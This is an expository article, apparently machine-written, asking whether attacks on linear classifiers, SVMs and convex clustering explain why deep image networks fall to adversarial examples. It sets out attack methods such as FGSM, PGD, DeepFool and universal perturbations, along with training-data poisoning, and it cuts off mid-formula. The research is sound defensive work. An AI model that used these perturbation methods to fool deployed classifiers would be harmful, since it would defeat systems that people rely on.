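# Can attacks on simple learning models explain the adversarial vulnerability of deep networks?

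## What an adversarial attack is, and the case for studying simple models

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate, usually small change to data that makes the model's output wrong. The best-known cases involve images. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after noise too faint for people to see is added. Such attacks also work through printed photographs and 3D-printed objects, and on many kinds of model besides neural networks.

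A deep network passes its input through many layers of simple operations. The numerical settings of these operations, called weights or parameters, come from training on examples. Anyone who has the weights can calculate what the network will do with a particular image. It is much harder to explain in general why a faint pattern makes a network mistake a pig for an airliner, and researchers have offered explanations that contradict each other. One response is to first study attacks on a *proxy model*, a stand-in simple enough to solve exactly. Researchers then need experiments or proofs to determine whether a lesson from the proxy is also true of deep networks. If it is, the lesson has *carried over*.

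### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

A classifier is a function that assigns a label y to an input x, where x is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. With two labels, the classifier can use a single score, assigning +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the score is zero. For example, if x has two numbers and the score is 2x₁ − x₂, the boundary is a straight line, and the point (1, 1.5) has a score of 0.5, so it gets the label +1.

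The *loss* L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x when the correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss. An attacker instead holds θ fixed and changes x to increase the loss. To do this, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel. Each entry measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

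The change δ that the attacker adds is the *adversarial perturbation*, and the *perturbation budget* ε limits its size, which depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. In the example, the perturbation (−0.2, +0.2) has ℓ∞ size 0.2 and ℓ2 size of about 0.28. It moves the point to (0.8, 1.7), where the score is −0.1 and the label flips. If the budget is 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm instead, no perturbation can flip the label, because the boundary is about 0.22 away. A claim that a model is robust "at 0.2" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm. Neither norm perfectly measures what a person would notice. For example, a slight rotation of a photograph can fool a network, and it changes many pixels by a lot even though a person may barely notice it.

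### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks by when they occur. A *test-time attack*, which NIST calls evasion, changes an input given to a trained model, as with the pig. A *training-data attack*, or poisoning, changes the examples the model learns from, as when a spammer plants misleading messages in the data for a spam filter. Poisoning is harder to reason about because changing the data changes the θ that training produces, so the attacker has to anticipate the outcome of a whole training run.

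Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. In a *white-box* attack they know everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack they know little or nothing, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but NIST studies the white-box case mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

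An attacker without access to a model's weights can still compute a perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. If the perturbation fools the target, this is called *attack transfer*. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) measured attack transfer between two networks that classify handwritten digits, one ordinary and one trained to resist attacks. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network gave the resistant one an error rate of 19.6%, and those computed on the resistant network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%. Attack transfer is different from carry-over, though the two are easy to confuse. A perturbation computed on a linear model may well fool a deep network even if the two models fail for unrelated reasons.

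### Two standard attacks and one defence

The attacker's problem is to find the δ within the budget that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a very cheap approximate answer, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. In the two-number example, the signs are (−, +), which gives the perturbation (−0.2, +0.2) used above. For a linear score, no attacker with the same ℓ∞ budget can do better. For a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. If the loss rises for a short distance and then falls, a full step of ε overshoots the peak. Mądry and colleagues strongly discourage relying on FGSM for this reason.

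*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, for example, the attack can change direction after each step of 0.05, but no pixel ends up more than 0.2 from its original value. Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points. Zheng and Li, whose work is discussed below, trace its use as a strong white-box baseline to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark for testing defences. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues report that many random restarts end at very similar losses, which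 is some evidence that it is not missing a far worse one.

The main defence builds the attack into training. *Adversarial training* replaces the usual objective with a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer draws a batch of examples, attacks each one using the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues instead lowered the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples. For a maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions), this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs a model still gets right under attack, so the network's robust accuracy against FGSM was 82.1% after this training, though it could be lower against a stronger attack.

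### The argument for proxies

A deep network is hard to understand even though its owner can inspect all of it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit and an experimenter can record every weight. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe that the full list of a network's activations and gradients is, in a sense, a perfect explanation of everything it does. That list is also close to useless, because it yields no general principle.

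The case for proxies runs roughly as follows.

1. A deep network's training objective is non-convex. It has many valleys, and the random initial weights help decide which one training ends in. The same data can therefore yield many different networks.
2. Once trained, the network has no simple formula for its decision, and so none for the perturbation that would do it the most harm. Researchers can run attacks and record what happens, but they cannot derive the result from the equations.
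3. Some simple models avoid both difficulties. Their objective has exactly one minimum, so the solution is a definite function of the data, and a mathematician can ask how it shifts when the data shift.
4. For such a model one can work out whether an attack exists, where it points and how large it must be. Sometimes the answer is a *closed-form solution*, an explicit formula that needs no iterative search.
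5. If the same cause is at work in deep networks, they should show the same pattern. Experiments can check whether they do.

The third step needs care because convexity alone does not guarantee a single solution. It rules out local minima that are not global, but the objective can still have a flat bottom where every point is a solution. Strong convexity guarantees a single solution by requiring the objective to curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

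Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, start from this line of thought and ask "whether we can understand the attack for a simple learning model". They choose a strongly convex clustering model and find conditions under which perturbing the data leaves its clusters unchanged. They avoid image-recognition networks because, they say, it is usually hard to write down an explicit objective and decision function for such networks. That seems slightly off, since engineers write down an objective every time they train one. The difficulty is that nobody can write down the solution in usable form.

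The fifth step has precedents. One is adversarial training, which updates the weights at the worst-case input. This method rests on Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues state for functions that are convex in the parameters. Deep networks violate that condition, but adversarial training still makes them far more robust. Another precedent, from outside the study of attacks, is the deep linear network. Simon and colleagues describe these networks, which keep the layers of a deep network but drop every nonlinear operation. Under suitable starting conditions, their training has an exact solution, in which they learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before complicated ones.

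Explaining the vulnerability of deep networks would have practical value. NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of information-theoretic security proofs that much of modern cryptography relies on, so defenders adopt measures because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

### What a simple model can leave out

Simplifying a model may remove the very thing that causes the failure. Goodfellow and colleagues point out, for example, that a shallow linear model cannot be constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs, whereas a network with a large enough hidden layer can. A deep network could therefore be robust in a way that a linear model cannot, and it would be wrong to conclude from the linear model that such robustness is impossible.

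Philosophers of science have met this problem in other fields. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) divides very simple models into two groups. *Embedded* toy models belong to a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet is false, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and correct the orbit. *Autonomous* toy models have no such theory behind them. The paper's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid and people move only when fewer than about 30% of their neighbours belong to their own group. Segregated districts still form. The model leaves out income and education, and there is no general theory of cities with which to calculate their effects. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives *how-possibly* understanding, meaning that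 it shows segregation can arise without strong prejudice but not whether it did arise that way in a real city such as Chicago.

Most proxies for deep networks are more like Schelling's grid than like the Sun and one planet, because no established theory of deep learning explains how to start from a linear classifier and add the missing layers back. (Very wide networks are a partial exception, since mathematicians can derive the simple model from the network itself in a certain limit of infinite width.) Solving the attack on a proxy therefore shows how vulnerability could arise, and experiments must determine whether it arises that way in deep networks. *Position* (2026) makes a similar point about deep learning theory in general, arguing that its stylised models often depart from frontier systems and that understanding the mechanisms requires probing trained models directly. Such experiments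 are much easier on networks than on Chicago, because researchers can retrain a network with one layer more or fewer as often as they like.

Another difficulty is that many different proxies can reproduce the same fact. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate this with a parody that "explains" two well-known puzzles by counting the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters. The puzzles are double descent (test error falls, rises, then falls again as a network grows) and grokking (a network masters new examples long after it has fitted its training data). The count tracks test performance but is worthless as an explanation, and they conclude that a theory has to predict things beyond the data that suggested it. Adversarial examples raise the same problem, because opposite explanations both imply that attacks exist. Early accounts attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep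 networks, while Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the networks' near-linearity.

Explaining the vulnerability may also not require explaining the network at all. Mądry and colleagues point out that ordinary training minimises average loss on ordinary data, with no adversary in the objective, so there was never any reason to expect a robust model. This is a good argument, and it leads directly to adversarial training as the remedy. But leaving attackers out of the objective does not by itself make a model fragile, and the argument doesn't predict the direction of a successful perturbation or how large it must be, which a useful proxy would have to do.

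### Four tests for a proxy

The objections suggest judging a proxy by whether it correctly predicts the existence, direction and size of attacks on deep networks, and what reduces them.

The easiest test for a simple model to pass is existence, meaning that it has adversarial examples at all. On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model with several labels) an error rate of 99.9%, compared with 89.4% for a maxout network. Nearly any rival to the linear model would also pass this test.

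Predicting the direction of an attack is a harder test. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget. Treating a deep network as linear around x gives a predicted direction for the network too. An experimenter can then compare the errors caused by moving the same distance in that direction, in a random direction, and along the path PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues report that random noise seldom causes errors where FGSM causes many, so the linear prediction is far better than chance. PGD causes even more errors, so the prediction is only approximate.

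Attacks on a network can test a proxy's prediction about perturbation size. If the proxy implies that no perturbation below 0.1 can change the network's answer, but PGD changes it at 0.01, the prediction is too high by at least a factor of ten. A successful attack proves that a small enough perturbation exists, whereas a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. These tests can therefore show that a proxy makes networks look too safe much more easily than they can show that it makes them look too vulnerable. In a training-data attack, size means the amount of change to the data.

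The last test concerns remedies, where a simple model can be right about one and wrong about another. In logistic regression, an attacker who can change each input feature by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That suggests two defences: adversarial training, or a penalty on the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried both on maxout networks. Adversarial training produced the large fall in error described above. The penalty, applied to the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its own training data, even though that coefficient was a hundredth of the ε that worked for adversarial training. Smaller coefficients brought no regularisation benefit.

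## Linear classifiers and support vector machines

The simplest proxy for a deep network is a linear classifier, which computes the score s(x) = w·x + b and uses its sign as the label. Here w holds one weight per input feature, b is a constant, and w·x means w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A few lines of algebra give the direction and size of the best test-time attack on this model.

### The worst perturbation of a linear score

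Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, and the attacker can choose each term separately. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it equal to ε|wᵢ|. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore

δ = ε · sign(w), and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

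The attacker can lower the score by the same amount by reversing the sign of every coordinate of the perturbation. An attack on x can succeed only if ε‖w‖₁ is at least |s(x)|, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has ℓ∞ norm |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each input contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the total shift is 1. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03. With a million such inputs, deliberately chosen signs shift the score by 1,000 and random signs by about 1. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output, while random noise of the same size usually has little effect.

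Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The same algebra solves adversarial training for this model. Logistic regression has the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m = y·s(x) is positive when the label is right. The worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, whatever the input, so the inner maximum in adversarial training has an exact value:

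minimise over w and b the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·s(x)))

(The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well, which gives the right sign only when y = +1.)

Adversarial training puts the term ε‖w‖₁ inside the logarithm of the loss, so its effect fades as the margin grows. An ordinary L1 penalty, which also uses the absolute values of the weights, adds the same amount to the loss however well the model is doing. If ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the adversarial term raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.31 for a point on the boundary, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for a point with a margin of 5. The L1 penalty therefore overstates the danger to points that are already safe. It overstates the danger further when there are several classes, because a single perturbation δ usually cannot align with every class's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why the L1 penalty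 performed so badly on their maxout networks when adversarial training performed well.

### Closed forms for support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to separate two classes with the widest possible gap. Training finds the weights w that minimise ½‖w‖₂² plus C times the total amount by which examples fall short of a margin of 1. A large C makes the model fit its training data closely, while a small C regularises it strongly, which keeps the weights small. The objective is convex and has only one optimal w.

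Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the best attacks on a trained SVM under the ℓ2 norm. Their simplest case is the smallest perturbation r that changes the label of one sample. To reach the boundary, w·r has to cancel the score. Any part of r that runs parallel to the boundary adds length without changing the score, so the shortest r points straight at the boundary:

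r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂

For the score 2x₁ − x₂ and the point (1, 1.5) from the previous section, this gives r = (−0.2, 0.1), which has length about 0.22. The perturbed point lies exactly on the boundary, so the attacker makes r slightly larger to cross it.

The second attack uses one perturbation against a whole class. Every point with a positive score has the same best direction, −w/‖w‖₂, so the best perturbation with ℓ2 norm at most ε is −ε·w/‖w‖₂. It changes the label of every point in the class within ε of the boundary. For the negative class, the perturbation has the opposite sign.

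A *universal perturbation* is a single perturbation meant to fool the model on all the data. With a large enough budget, the best one is the class attack aimed at whichever class is more common. Let θ be the share of the data that the model labels positive. No universal perturbation can fool more than max(θ, 1−θ) of the data, and the proof is short:

1. Adding r to any input changes its score by w·r, which is the same number for every input.
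2. If w·r is negative, every score falls. A negative score stays negative, so only positive points can change label, and they make up a share θ of the data.
3. If w·r is positive, every score rises, and only the negative points can change label. Their share is 1−θ.
4. If w·r is zero, nothing changes. The share fooled is therefore at most the larger of θ and 1−θ.

The experiments reach this limit. On an SVM that separates handwritten 0s from 1s, Su and colleagues report a fooling rate of almost 53.66% once the perturbation has a length of 3. Ones make up 1,135 of the 2,115 test digits, which is also 53.66%. With smaller perturbations, the more common class is not always the better one to attack, since the rarer class may lie closer to the boundary.

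With more than two classes, an SVM computes a score w_l·x for each class l and picks the highest. The smallest attack on one sample moves it to the nearest boundary between its own class and another. A universal perturbation r adds w_l·r to the score of class l. Points already in the class that gains the most stay there, because no other class's score can overtake it. The perturbation can therefore fool at most a fraction of samples equal to 1 minus the share of the smallest class, which is 90% for ten equally common classes. Su and colleagues push all the data towards the rarest class by moving along its weight vector, which they describe as an approximate choice. A perturbation of length 1 fooled 90.48% of handwritten digits, and one of length 0.5 fooled 89.60% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

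These formulas require a flat boundary. Su and Li (2022) had to find the smallest perturbation numerically for SVMs with nonlinear kernels (*An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*).

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear classifiers. Engineers often build networks from units that are linear over much of their range because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive inputs, a network of these units is exactly linear. The *linearity hypothesis* is that deep networks are too linear to resist perturbations designed for linear models.

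The hypothesis predicts that FGSM, which is exact for logistic regression, will also cause deep networks to misclassify inputs. Experiments in 2014 confirmed this prediction. Besides the results on handwritten digits described earlier, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. An ε of 0.007, about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified a photograph.

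A control experiment with random noise also fits the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with ordinary training. Random signs rarely line up with the weights, so training on them does little to protect a network against an attack whose signs are aligned with the weights.

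This evidence supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis. FGSM succeeds if the loss is higher after one particular step of size ε, so the network could still be strongly curved in other directions or beyond that distance. The linear account is nevertheless still standard. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theory of deep learning published in 2026, derives adversarial examples from a first-order approximation and calls the calculation "the cleanest explanation" of why they are not numerical accidents.

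### DeepFool: the linear formula, repeated

If a network is only roughly linear, the SVM formula will move an input close to the boundary but not quite to it. An attacker can then apply the formula again from the new point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack based on this idea to measure how robust deep classifiers are.

For two classes, let f(x) be the network's score. DeepFool computes the gradient ∇f at the current point, treats the network as a linear classifier with those weights, and moves to that classifier's boundary:

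xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − f(xₖ) · ∇f(xₖ) / ‖∇f(xₖ)‖₂²

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes how the attack works with several classes. Each step estimates the distance to the boundary of every other class by dividing the difference in scores by the length of the difference in gradients, then moves towards the nearest boundary. The attack repeats this until the label changes.

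When the input is a single number, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Take f(x) = x² − 1 and start at x = 2, where the score is 3 and the slope is 4. The first step goes to 2 − 3/4 = 1.25, the second to 1.025 and the third to about 1.0003, close to the boundary at 1. The first step would have reached the boundary exactly if f were linear, but here it covers only three quarters of the distance, so an attacker who applied the linear formula once would have stopped short.

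DeepFool usually finds smaller perturbations than FGSM, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that it is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation for a neural network. The length of the perturbation it finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The need for several steps also shows that the linear formula, when applied to a neural network, is a good guide to the direction of the next small move but a less reliable guide to the total distance.

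### Universal perturbations of deep networks

In a linear classifier with two classes, the best direction of attack is the same for every point in a class, so universal perturbations follow directly. They are less obviously possible for a deep network, whose gradient differs from image to image, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found that they exist there too. The method takes images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, DeepFool finds a small addition that makes it succeed, and the algorithm then brings the total back within the size limit.

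The test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One perturbation changed the labels that ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, gave to 84.0% of the validation images. Later methods fool networks more often. In a comparison by *FG-UAP* (2022), the original method fooled five networks on 77.8% to 93.3% of images, while the paper's method fooled six networks on 91.53% to 98.45%.

The limit of max(θ, 1−θ) is 50% for two equally common classes, but for a linear model with 1,000 equally common classes the limit is 99.9%. Every measured rate falls below 99.9%, so comparing these rates with the two-class limit does not show that deep networks are far more vulnerable than linear ones. More classes also mean more boundaries, so a point is likely to lie closer to one of them. On handwritten digits, Su and colleagues needed perturbations with an average length of 1.74 to fool the SVM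 that separates 0s from 1s, but only 0.20 for the SVM with all ten digits. The fooling rate also counts any change of label, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a dog for an airliner.

A limit of 99.9% rules out almost nothing. Two balanced classes would make a better test, because a universal perturbation can fool at most half the data if the boundary is flat, but might fool much more if it is curved.

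Other features of the attacks are also relevant to the proxy. The perturbed ImageNet images mostly end up with a few *dominant labels*, much as a linear classifier sends all its data towards one class. The perturbations also transfer between networks. The one computed on ResNet-152 fooled five other networks on 45.5% to 50.5% of images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) tested an existing method, AT-UAP, whose perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled that network on 92.55% of images and four others on 53.51% to 79.13%.

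The linear explanation starts to fail when we consider the direction of the attack. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions in which a network's decision boundary curves most strongly, averaged over many images. They then moved images along these directions and recorded the score for each class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, one direction looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. The network labels a picture of a deer as a frog whether this pattern is added or subtracted.

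A linear score cannot behave like this, because if adding a pattern raises the score for "frog", subtracting it must lower the score. Jetley and colleagues found the direction by looking for curvature, which a linear classifier does not have. The networks do resemble a linear classifier in one respect, since moving along such a direction changes the class score by roughly the same amount whatever else the image contains. The linear proxy correctly predicts that universal perturbations exist and that they favour certain labels, but it leaves out the curvature on which they depend in these networks.

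### Boundary tilting

Another problem for the linearity hypothesis is that a linear classifier need not be vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first challenged the argument from dimension. An attacker's shift ε‖w‖₁ grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score that the attacker has to overcome. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 50 times as many inputs, and trained an SVM on each version. The perturbation needed to fool 99% of the test digits was just as visible in the large images as in the small ones.

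This correction is fair, but enlarging an image mostly repeats information already there. The correction leaves open what happens when the extra pixels carry new detail.

Their next example, which is harder to answer, uses images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight. If that weight is 1, a black image scores 2,500 below the boundary, and ‖w‖₁ is 5,000. The formula from the start of this section then gives a smallest budget of 2,500 / 5,000 = 0.5, which turns the right half mid-grey. A person would also find that image ambiguous, so this linear model with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples in any useful sense.

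On this account, a linear classifier is vulnerable because of the angle of its boundary. Suppose the averages of two classes lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the second coordinate hardly varies. The weights (1, 0) put the boundary at a distance of 1 from each average. The weights (1, 10) give the same labels as long as the first coordinate stays at ±1 and the second within 0.05 of zero. But the boundary is now only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each average, and an attacker can cross it with a small change to the second coordinate. Tanay and Griffin call this *boundary tilting*.

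Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, give the general formula. If i and j are the averages of two classes of equal size, the average distance from the data to the boundary is

d = ½ ‖j − i‖₂ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and the line joining the averages, not the class share used earlier, and misclassified points count as negative distances. At θ = 0 the boundary is as far from the data as it can be. As θ approaches 90° the distance approaches zero, but accuracy need not fall if the boundary tilts in a direction where the data barely vary.

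Regularisation controls the tilt through the length of w. When the weights are small, even correctly classified points incur some loss, and training pushes both classes away from the boundary. When the weights can grow freely, only the misclassified points matter, and training tilts the boundary to classify them correctly. On 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4° under the strongest regularisation that Tanay and Griffin tried and about 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength.

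The black-and-white images show the same effect. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of them with pure noise, a regularised SVM tilted by only 3°. An SVM without regularisation fitted every training image, tilted by 87°, and became vulnerable to faint, noise-like perturbations. These resemble the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet much more than the visible smudges that fool an ordinary linear classifier on digits. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting.

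One of their own results counts against this. They whitened the digit data, rescaling it so that it varied equally in every direction, and trained another SVM with the regularisation that gave the best performance. Its test error was only 1.5%, but its angle was 90° to two decimal places, and a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer. A classifier can evidently be extremely tilted and still generalise well. The penalty on the weights protects the model only when it applies to the pixels themselves, and the layers of a deep network transform the pixels many times.

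The remedy has only partly carried over to deep networks. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits with two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. The stronger setting cut the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attacks on that network needed larger and more recognisable perturbations. But in their experience, weight decay helps less as networks become more nonlinear. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works on deep networks by removing the tilt.

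### Training against a one-step attack

If a two-class network were linear across the whole perturbation budget, a single FGSM step would find the worst perturbation. Adversarial training with FGSM would then protect the network against every attack of the same size, with much less computation than PGD training. The linear proxy's prediction about this remedy can be tested directly, and it often fails.

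A network trained with plain FGSM can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a network whose robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass through the training data). The network still resisted FGSM, so nothing in the training loop looked wrong, and accuracy on unperturbed images rose as the collapse began.

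A linear model could not fail in this way, because FGSM and PGD would find the same perturbation. The network must have become nonlinear within the perturbation budget, so that the gradient at the original image no longer points towards the most damaging perturbation. Even a universal perturbation, which applies the same pattern to every image, can exploit this. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with universal perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Accuracy under attack was 9.2% for a network with ordinary training, 51.0% after FGSM training and 86.1% after PGD training.

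According to *SORA* (2026), some remedies for collapse add random noise before the FGSM step, and others adjust the step size during training. Starting from a pretrained network can also help. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that FGSM training from scratch ended with almost no robustness to PGD at a budget of 8. Fine-tuning a pretrained network with FGSM remained stable at budgets below 16 when it trained small added modules, and below 24 when it changed only the network's bias terms.

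Whether one-step training collapses can also depend on the random seed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a training recipe with a modified one-step attack. When FGSM replaced that attack and the rest of the recipe stayed the same, training on CIFAR-10 collapsed in one of three runs that differed only in their random seed. The other two reached 49.34% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, compared with 49.62% for the recipe with the modified attack. One step can therefore be enough for training, provided that the network stays close to linear within the perturbation budget. The proxy assumes this linearity, but in a deep network training can preserve or destroy it.

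Researchers can measure how linear a trained network is. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a method that moves along the FGSM direction and sums how far the network's score for the correct label departs from linear behaviour. Another method computes the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps of PGD. The similarity is 1 for a linear score with two classes, because the gradients always point the same way, and near 0 for unrelated directions.

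In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) made this comparison on small convolutional networks that classify pictures of clothing. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for a network trained against PGD with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained with ε = 0.2, neither of which is close to 1. When Durgule attacked both networks at ε = 0.2, the one with the better-aligned gradients had a robust accuracy of only 8.35%, compared with 68.24% for the other. The networks are small, were tested on a single dataset, and differ in their training budgets as well as their linearity. Even so, the simplest reading of the linearity hypothesis, that more linear networks are more vulnerable, does not explain why the two did almost equally well at ε = 0.1, with robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%.

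## Convex clustering

The attacks on linear classifiers and support vector machines all took place at test time. Zheng and Li study a training-data attack on convex clustering, a method that sorts points into groups without using labels. The attack succeeds if it changes the groups. Zheng and Li write ε for the perturbation and a for the budget.

### The model and its single solution

Convex clustering gives every data point xᵢ its own centroid yᵢ and chooses the centroids by solving

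minimise over y₁, …, yₙ: ½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

The first sum keeps each centroid near its own point, and the second draws centroids together. The weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 sets how strongly centroids i and j attract each other, and γ scales all the attractions. Two points belong to the same cluster if their centroids coincide. At γ = 0, every centroid equals its own point. As γ grows, centroids merge until they all equal the overall mean, provided that positive weights link all the points, directly or through others.

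The two sums act as different forces on each centroid. Its own point pulls it like a spring, with a force that grows with distance, while every other centroid pulls it with constant strength γwᵢⱼ at any distance.

Zheng and Li's main example has four points on a line, at 0, 2, 10 and 14, with every weight equal to 1. They don't specify γ, but 2.5 is a suitable value. Each of the two right centroids then pulls each left centroid to the right by 2.5, for a total of 5. The left pair has mean 1, so its shared centroid is at 6. The right pair has mean 12 and is pulled left by the same amount, so its shared centroid is at 7. The minimiser is therefore [6, 6, 7, 7], and the clusters are {0, 2} and {10, 14}.

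Zheng and Li give [1, 1, 12, 12] as the solution, but the objective is 115 there and only 65 at [6, 6, 7, 7]. Their values are the cluster means, which may have been substituted for the centroids after the solver finished. Both solutions give the same clusters, so the error does not affect their conclusions about the clusters.

The solution is unique because the objective is strongly convex. Suppose two different sets of centroids, Y and Y′, both minimized the objective. At their midpoint, the attraction term would be no higher than the average of its values at Y and Y′, and the squared term would be lower than its average by ⅛‖Y − Y′‖². The midpoint would then have a lower objective value than either, so neither could be a minimum. Sun, Toh and Yuan (2018), in *Convex Clustering*, contrast this with k-means, which can return different solutions from different starting points.

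### When the clusters survive

Sun and colleagues also proved when convex clustering recovers a given partition. Let cluster α have n_α points with mean x̄_α, and let W_α be the total weight between its points and all points outside it. For two points i and j in the same cluster, let μᵢⱼ measure how differently they are tied to the other clusters: for each other cluster, take the absolute difference between the total weight from i and the total weight from j, then add these differences up. The theorem uses two bounds:

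γmin = the largest value of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / (n_α wᵢⱼ − μᵢⱼ) over all pairs i, j in the same cluster α

γmax = the smallest value of ‖x̄_α − x̄_β‖ / (W_α/n_α + W_β/n_β) over all pairs of clusters α, β

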